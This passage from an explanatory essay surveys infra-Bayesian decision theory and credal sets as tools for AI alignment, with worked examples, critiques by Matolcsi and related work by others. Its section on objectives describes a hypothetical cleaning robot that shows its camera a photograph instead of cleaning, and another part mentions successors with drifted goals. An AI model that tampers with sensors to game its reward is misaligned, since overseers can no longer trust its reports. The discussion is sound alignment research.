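Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, in which the environment responds to the agent's policy. A transparent box contains $1. An opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The predictor has already made its prediction when the agent chooses, so two-boxing always yields $1 more than one-boxing would have, but agents that one-box usually end up with more money than agents that two-box.

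Let a be the probability that the predictor is right. A one-boxing agent can expect 10a dollars. A two-boxing agent receives $1 when the predictor is right and $11 when it is wrong, which averages a + 11(1 − a) = 11 − 10a. One-boxing is therefore better when

10a > 11 − 10a, or a > 0.55.

At an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing is worth $9 and two-boxing $2. At 0.55, both are worth $5.50. In the better-known version with $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is only 0.5005.

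The simulated agent correctly switches from two boxes to one when the predictor's accuracy reaches 0.55. But the program gives it the payoffs and that accuracy, so it has nothing to learn. It also has no Knightian uncertainty, because each policy leads to a single known distribution. A Bayesian that compared whole policies using the same information would make the same choices. Aryal and colleagues argue that their agent one-boxes for a better reason than evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's choice as evidence about the prediction. Both approaches recommend the same action here, so the experiment can't show which reason is better.

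The "fuzzy" version of infra-Bayesianism, whose hypotheses can include measures that don't add up to 1, offers another way to handle the problem. Suppose the predictor is perfect, but the hypothesis leaves the prediction open instead of making it depend on the policy. With an ordinary credal set, the worst case for one-boxing is an empty box, so maximin recommends two-boxing. A fuzzy hypothesis deletes every history in which the prediction is wrong and replaces the deleted probability with an offset, as if the agent had received the highest possible reward. After dividing the payoffs by 11 so that they lie between 0 and 1, we get these values:

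| Hypothesis and choice | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credal set, one box | 10/11 | 0 | 0 |
| Credal set, two boxes | 1 | 1/11 | 1/11 |
| Fuzzy, one box | 10/11 | 1 | 10/11 |
| Fuzzy, two boxes | 1 | 1/11 | 1/11 |

Changing only one entry reverses the decision. The worst case for each choice is now the one in which the predictor was right, so the agent takes one box. The change is harmless if the predictor is never wrong. If the predictor sometimes errs, the same hypothesis would leave out a real risk of getting nothing, so the hypothesis would have to include errors at a realistic rate.

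## What the approach could contribute to AI alignment

Infra-Bayesians want guarantees for AI systems far more capable than the bandit algorithms they have analysed so far. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* lists four settings that matter for alignment: the open world, an agent that is part of its environment, an agent that modifies itself or builds successors, and interaction with other agents. Gelb argues that in these settings the true environment can't be among an agent's hypotheses. A credal hypothesis can leave part of each setting unspecified, and what the agent can still guarantee depends on what the hypothesis specifies about the rest.

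### Four settings without a true hypothesis

The open world is the most general case, because nobody can write an exact model of it. Suppose an agent manages a hospital's backup battery, which can power the building for ten hours. Engineers understand the battery but can't model what causes power cuts. A causal law could describe the battery exactly and allow any pattern of cuts of up to eight hours, with enough time to recharge in between. If the law is true, an agent that always recharges the battery to at least 80% is guaranteed to keep the hospital powered, whether the cuts come from storms, accidents or sabotage. The guarantee doesn't cover a twelve-hour cut, which would make the law false.

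An AI system also runs on hardware inside the world it acts on, so a fault, an attacker or the system itself can change its program. Without specifying how the hardware fails, a law could require only that it carries out each chosen action with a probability of at least 0.999, whatever has happened before. A plan of 100 steps then runs as intended with a probability of at least 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90. If rewards can't be negative, the plan's expected reward is at least 90% of what it would be on perfect hardware. But this law still treats the agent as separate from its environment. It assigns histories to policies, which only makes sense if the agent has a definite policy even after something has rewritten its program.

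An agent that modifies itself needs a model of itself, and that model can't be exact. Gelb connects this with the worry that an aligned system might create a successor, or develop a subsystem, with different goals. Suppose an agent can guarantee an average reward of 0.5 on its own. If its law doesn't constrain what a proposed successor would do, the successor's worst-case reward is 0, and a maximin agent won't build it. If tests or a proof justify a law under which the successor gets an average reward of at least 0.6 by the original agent's measure, the agent will build it. The guarantee weakens with each new version. If each version keeps the original goal with a probability of at least 0.99, the guaranteed probability that the goal survives 50 versions is only about 0.61. Justifying the 0.99 is the hard part, particularly when the successor is more capable than its testers, and a credal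 set doesn't help with that.

When an agent meets other agents, the simplest law places no constraints on their behaviour. This works well in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Kosoy explains in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme, that two infra-Bayesian agents that can randomise will converge to a Nash equilibrium in such games, provided their hypotheses include the right laws.

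The approach works less well when the agents could cooperate. Suppose two hunters earn 4 each if both hunt a stag. A hunter who goes after the stag alone earns nothing, and one who hunts hares earns 3 whatever the other does. If each leaves the other's choice open, hunting the stag has a worst case of 0, so both hunt hares. A narrower law can fix this. Two exact copies with the same source of random numbers can each learn that the other always makes the same choice, and under that law hunting the stag guarantees 4. Agents with different goals or priors are harder to describe. In a later review of the programme, Kosoy describes Hanna Gabor's new approach, "infra-Bayesian haggling", as the most promising direction for problems with several agents.

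### From a theorem to a safe system

Kosoy aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, of which infra-Bayesianism is one part. She compares the proofs she hopes for with those in cryptography. A proof that an AI design is aligned under some set of assumptions wouldn't guarantee that it is safe, but it would let people concentrate on checking those assumptions. A provably secure protocol still fails if someone uses a birthday as a password, and a provably aligned design could also fail if its assumptions are false. Kosoy also thinks experiments can't replace theory, because without a theory it is hard to know whether experimental results will carry over to larger systems and new situations.

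For such a proof to make a real system safe, four things have to be in place:

| Requirement | What credal sets contribute | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| A formal guarantee | The environment only has to satisfy one of the agent's laws, and no hypothesis has to describe it exactly | A learning theorem, and regret bounds for bandits and repeated tasks of fixed length |
| A law that is true and informative | True laws become easier to state, but designers still have to find informative ones | Examples, but no general method |
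| A tractable algorithm | Coarse laws can simplify a model, but worst cases can add to the computation | An efficient algorithm for a special class of bandits |
| A correct objective | Nothing directly | An informal proposal |

Credal sets help most with the formal guarantee, but they don't remove every obstacle to it. One remaining obstacle is that irreversible mistakes can make learning impossible, as in the choice between heaven and hell. One of Kosoy's ideas is to start the agent with a few actions that its designers know to be safe. The agent uses these to discover more safe actions, and its designers compare it only with policies that use actions it could have discovered this way.

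Learning can also be impractically slow even when every mistake is reversible. Suppose an agent earns nothing until it types a 20-bit password into a terminal, and can try as often as it likes. This world has a short description, and 20 correct key presses lead to the reward. But there are 1,048,576 possible passwords, so the agent needs about 524,000 attempts on average, and each additional bit doubles that number. Kosoy uses passwords to show that regret can grow much faster than the complexity of the world and the time it takes to get from one state to another. A credal set can avoid this regret only by lowering the reward the agent is measured against. If the law allows the password to change after every attempt, it guarantees no reward, so the agent has no regret however long it spends guessing.

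### Is the law informative enough?

David Matolcsi, a mathematician who studied the theory under Kosoy, examined what low regret implies about an agent's behaviour. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, he concludes that the general guarantees are so far "pretty weak", though he thinks the theory may bring researchers closer to stronger ones.

His main examples involve agents that behave foolishly whenever the world follows a certain pattern. To put numbers on one, suppose a sunny day is worth 10 to an agent and a rainy day is worth 0. The agent can touch a hot stove, which lowers its payoff by 1 and doesn't affect the weather. It touches the stove every day as long as sun and rain strictly alternate, and never again once the pattern breaks.

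Suppose each of the agent's laws specifies only a range for the daily probability of sun. Under most of these laws, a long alternating pattern is extremely unlikely, so the habit does almost no harm in the long run. The exception is the vacuous law, which allows any weather. Under that law, an adversary could make the weather alternate, leaving the agent with an average of 4 a day, but permanent rain would leave it with nothing. Permanent rain is therefore the worst case, and it soon breaks the pattern. The agent has low regret under every law, but if the weather does alternate, it burns itself every day.

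A more informative law rules out this habit. Suppose the agent also has the law that every other day is sunny, while the days in between may be anything. An agent that leaves the stove alone can then count on 5 a day, but one with the habit can count on only 4, because the adversary can produce the alternating pattern without giving the agent any extra sunshine. The habit therefore has a regret of 1 a day, so an agent that learns this law can't have the habit.

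The law needn't describe the whole pattern. Matolcsi also considers sequences based on square-free numbers, which are not divisible by 4, 9 or any larger square. Suppose it rains on days with square-free numbers and is sunny on all others, which gives an average of about 3.92 a day. Under a simple law, every day whose number is divisible by 4 or 9 is sunny, which guarantees 3.33. An agent that touched the stove daily would earn only 2.92, so low regret under this law rules out touching it every day.

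But an agent with low regret can still touch the stove on half the days, which still leaves it with 3.42. As in the earlier example with two levers, the agent can waste whatever it earns beyond what the law guarantees. Adding the law that days whose number is divisible by 25 are also sunny would raise the guarantee to 3.60, so the agent could waste less.

One proposed remedy is to add laws that limit how bad the unmodelled parts of the world can be on average. Matolcsi objects that such a law must specify a period for the average. If good and bad luck come in longer and longer runs, they will eventually break any law with a fixed period. A law about the agent's whole lifetime would have to depend on its discount factor, which conflicts with the definition of learnability. For example, if under some law the stove burns the agent for half its expected lifetime and then turns things to gold,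 the agent could test that law only by spending half its life touching the stove.

The prior over laws can also cause problems. Matolcsi imagines an environment that sends messages in Morse code, each promising a large reward if, until a certain date, the agent keeps taking an action it would otherwise avoid. The promise is false, and when the date passes, a new message names a later one. If the prior gives a high probability to true messages and very little to false ones, both Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents can keep believing the messages for a substantial part of their lives. A prior that favours simple hypotheses might prevent this in both theories, but Matolcsi leaves that question open.

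Critics also worry that an unlikely disaster, such as the meteor strike in the earlier example, will dominate the agent's decisions. If saying goodbye to friends is worth a little even when the meteor hits, an agent with the meteor in its credal set will give up work to say goodbye. Designers can avoid this by making the meteor a separate hypothesis with a small prior weight.

### Algorithms and trained networks

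A realistic model of the world has an enormous number of states. Just 100 objects that can each be in ten states have 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, and the time standard learning algorithms need grows with the number of states. Kosoy is looking for what she calls a frugal compositional language, which would build complicated hypotheses out of simple parts and let an agent quickly compute a good policy from a short description. Her work on ambiguous online learning, in which a learner may predict several labels at once, came out of this search, but in her later review she still describes finding such a language as very much an open problem.

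There has been more progress on regret than on computing time. *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, which announced the general regret bounds of 2025, notes that the algorithm behind them forms its beliefs much as a logical inductor does. This connects infra-Bayesianism with one of its rivals but doesn't make the algorithm fast.

It is also unclear how the theory applies to the neural networks that AI companies train, which contain no explicit list of laws and don't calculate lower expectations. Kosoy considers it plausible that deep learning already approximates learning with a suitable prior over complicated hypotheses. She gives this question a lower priority, partly because many academics work on it and partly because a breakthrough might speed up AI capabilities. Her plan for a real system allows a range of options, from formally verifying the finished code to building an algorithm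 only loosely based on the theory and arguing that the differences don't matter.

Matolcsi doubts that the approach will work in time. He expects the first AI systems that could threaten humanity to be collections of messy heuristics, about as close to an ideal agent as Napoleon was. He argues that a better theory of ideal agents would not have helped Napoleon's schoolteachers or the generals who fought him.

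Kosoy responds to this kind of doubt by arguing that a theory can be useful without exact calculations. For example, someone who designs engines will reason better if they understand heat, work and entropy, even if they never write down an equation. This is a reasonable case for doing the research, but better reasoning is a much weaker benefit than a guarantee. A regret bound proved for one algorithm doesn't necessarily hold for a network trained in a different way.

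### Giving the agent the right objective

A worst-case guarantee on the wrong reward doesn't align an agent. Suppose a cleaning robot's reward depends on how clean the room looks to its camera. Cleaning earns between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on what visitors do, which the law leaves open. Holding a photograph of a clean room in front of the camera earns 0.95 whatever the visitors do. The robot therefore uses the photograph instead of cleaning, and its guarantee of 0.95 is correct.

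Any agent that maximised this reward would do the same, but maximin can make the problem worse. Suppose the photograph earned only 0.7. A Bayesian robot that expected cleaning to earn 0.75 on average would clean the room, but the maximin robot would still use the photograph, because cleaning earns only 0.6 in the worst case. A cautious agent values predictable reward, and tampering with a sensor can make its reward more predictable than doing the task does.

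*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats this as a separate problem from non-realizability. One direction it proposes is to let rewards depend on states of the world that the agent doesn't observe, such as the number of people who have malaria. This makes learning harder, since the agent may never find out how well it is doing.

Kosoy's more ambitious proposal, Physicalist Superimitation, would have the AI infer its objective from its user. For every hypothesis in its prior, the AI would go through three steps:

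1. Identify all the agents that exist if the hypothesis is true.
2. Find the user among them, and discard the hypothesis if there isn't exactly one.
3. Infer the user's utility function, which describes how much the user values each outcome.

It would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility, using the utility function inferred under each hypothesis. It would identify the user as the agent with which it exchanged signals most directly early in its history, such as someone in the same room who could read its screen and whom it could see through a camera. It would consider only the user's behaviour from before it could influence them, so that it had nothing to gain from changing what they want.

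A well-known difficulty with the third step is that any behaviour is optimal for some utility function. A rock's behaviour, for instance, is optimal for a utility function that rewards lying still. Kosoy's solution is to score each interpretation by how well the behaviour achieves the supposed goal, minus a penalty for the interpretation's complexity. A goal that rewards doing exactly what the agent does takes about as long to describe as the behaviour itself, so the penalty offsets its close fit. She conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour would determine its utility function except for minor differences. She later added that the conjecture was false as stated, but that other versions might be true.

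In 2023, Kosoy described the whole proposal as an informal model that researchers would still have to turn into a toy model and then a realistic one. The theory of how the AI represents the universe uses credal sets, but using them doesn't show that the AI has correctly inferred what the user wants.

### Physicalism and the monotonicity dispute

The proposal relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, which tries to remove the line between an agent and its environment. An ordinary learning agent prefers hypotheses that explain its own observations simply. Scientists instead look for simple laws of physics, which would become very complicated if rewritten as predictions of the colours on one person's retina. Kosoy considers it dangerous for an agent to give its own viewpoint this special status, because an influential AI might conclude that someone is simulating the world for its benefit, while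 its user has no reason to believe the same.

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, uses hypotheses that jointly describe physical states and the results of computations. An operation called the bridge transform determines from each hypothesis which computations the universe runs. The agent is one of these computations, so it can locate itself in the universe without a special rule. Its values also depend on which computations run, and a person's experiences count as computations. If each hypothesis is a single exact distribution instead of a set of distributions, the transform fails, because it implies that almost every program is always running.

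The original version of the theory had an alarming consequence called the monotonicity principle, which makes an agent act as if no event could have negative value. In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, Matolcsi argues that the problem extends beyond physicalism. His argument assumes that each exact repetition of an experience adds less value or harm than the last, and that the agent leaves open what happens in places it can't observe, such as the inside of quarks.

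Suppose someone offers to give a child an ice cream if the agent creates a person and tortures them. Let the torture be worth −100 if it happens anywhere, however many copies there are, and the ice cream +1. If the agent refuses, the worst case is −100, because the same torture might already be happening elsewhere and the child gets no ice cream. If the agent accepts, the worst case is −99, so it accepts. A Bayesian would refuse unless it was about 99% sure that the torture was already happening elsewhere.

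Kosoy replied that the principle follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything at all to be simulated somewhere. Physicalism included that assumption because it gives hypotheses convenient mathematical properties when the agent refines its picture of the world. She conjectures that these properties are important for learning, but doesn't know whether they are necessary. She also denied wanting anyone to build a powerful AI on her current philosophical assumptions.

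*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents new definitions that remove the monotonicity requirement, which it calls the biggest limitation of the earlier theory. One way is to restrict what the worst case may add. For example, if one program's output determines whether a second program runs, the first must run too, but unrelated programs need not.

This removes the principle from the foundations of physicalism, but it only partly answers Matolcsi. If an agent's laws don't constrain the unobserved parts of the universe, the agent will still assume that the torture already happens there. It needs a law that makes this unlikely, and it can't get one by observing the inside of a quark. Matolcsi's first assumption is also disputable. If a second copy of the torture is as bad as the first, accepting the offer always makes things 99 worse, so a maximin agent refuses.

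### Other ways to use sets of models

Several other research programmes use sets of models to make AI systems more cautious, and most assume more about the world than infra-Bayesianism does.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter described a pessimistic agent in 2020. The agent starts with a Bayesian prior over models of the world and updates it with Bayes' rule. At each step it forms a set by adding models, from most to least probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the set. If three models have probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the set contains one model for β = 0.85, two for β = 0.95 and all three for β = 0.99. The agent can also leave a decision to a mentor, who may be a person.

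Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks for help goes to 0. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before. If nobody has ever disabled a power station, some models that fit all the evidence will predict that doing so ends all future reward. A high β keeps such a model in the set, so the agent avoids the action or asks its mentor. But the proofs assume that the true environment is among the agent's models, an assumption Gelb rejects. The agent is also an idealisation that nobody could run with a realistic class of models.

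Robust Markov decision processes make weaker assumptions about the environment's probabilities but need a manageable list of states. For each state and action, designers usually estimate the probabilities of the next state from data and define the credal set as all distributions within a certain distance of that estimate.

Suppose a walking robot receives a reward of 1 per step when it walks fast, 0.8 when it walks slowly, and nothing after a fall, with a discount factor of 0.9. Tests suggest that its probability of falling is 0.02 per step when it walks fast and 0.01 when it walks slowly, so fast walking has the higher expected discounted total, 8.5 compared with 7.3. But engineers have tested fast walking less, and given their data, the probability of falling could be as high as 0.1 for fast walking and 0.02 for slow walking. The worst-case totals are then 5.3 for fast walking and 6.8 for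 slow walking, so a robust robot, which chooses the action with the best worst case, walks slowly.

Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed in 2005 that a robust policy can be computed step by step if the worst case for each state and action is independent of the others. Assuming this independence often makes the agent too cautious, because it allows every floor in a building to be at its most slippery at once. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed in 2013 that without this assumption, the problem is NP-hard for general sets. These methods take the set as given, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent has to learn which of several sets is correct. Appel and Kosoy proved regret bounds for this harder problem in 2025, for robust decision processes.

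*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024), proposes using sets of models to check an AI system from outside. Its framework has three parts: a world model that describes how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model should be able to express Knightian uncertainty as well as exact probabilities. Suppose the specification limits the probability of a serious accident to 1%. The system passes if the candidate models give probabilities between 0.2% and 0.8%, but fails if one credible model gives 1.5%.

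This has an advantage over building caution into the agent, because the system under test can be an ordinary neural network. But the proof is only as reliable as the set of models it uses. Experts could write the models by hand or audit ones that an AI has learned, and either would be extremely difficult for a system that acts in the open world. The paper sets out a research programme and doesn't prove that any advanced AI system is safe.

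Machine-learning researchers have made the most progress in applying credal sets to trained networks, though mostly for classification, where the system labels inputs rather than acting. Caprio infers a credal set from several training sets that may come from different distributions, and derives bounds on a model's error under distributions in the credal set. Suppose a model that reads medical scans makes errors on 2%, 5% and 9% of patients at three hospitals. At a new hospital whose patients are any mixture of these three populations, its error rate is at most 9%. The bound may not apply if the new hospital has a different type of scanner.

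Kaizheng Wang and colleagues presented a simpler method in 2025, the credal wrapper. They take several networks trained for the same task and record the lowest and highest probability that any of them gives to each label. Suppose three networks give the labels cat, dog and fox these probabilities:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Network 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
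| Network 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Range | 0.5–0.7 | 0.1–0.4 | 0.1–0.3 |

The credal set contains every distribution within these ranges. To get a single prediction, the method starts each label's probability at its lower limit and moves it the same fraction of the way to its upper limit, choosing the fraction that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here the fraction is 3/7, which gives about 0.59 for cat, 0.23 for dog and 0.19 for fox. In tests on standard image datasets, the method was better than ordinary averaging at detecting images unlike those in the training data, and its probabilities were more accurate on corrupted images.

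Timo Löhr and colleagues (2025) instead choose the set by keeping every model that explains the training data nearly as well as the best one. Lowering the threshold for keeping a model makes the set more likely to contain the correct distribution but makes its predictions vaguer. Rules that discard priors after seeing evidence involve the same tradeoff.

Neither method ensures that the true distribution is in the set, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. An AI system could still ask a person for help when the range of probabilities is wide. Choosing actions by their worst case would also require predictions of each action's effects, which a set of label probabilities doesn't include.
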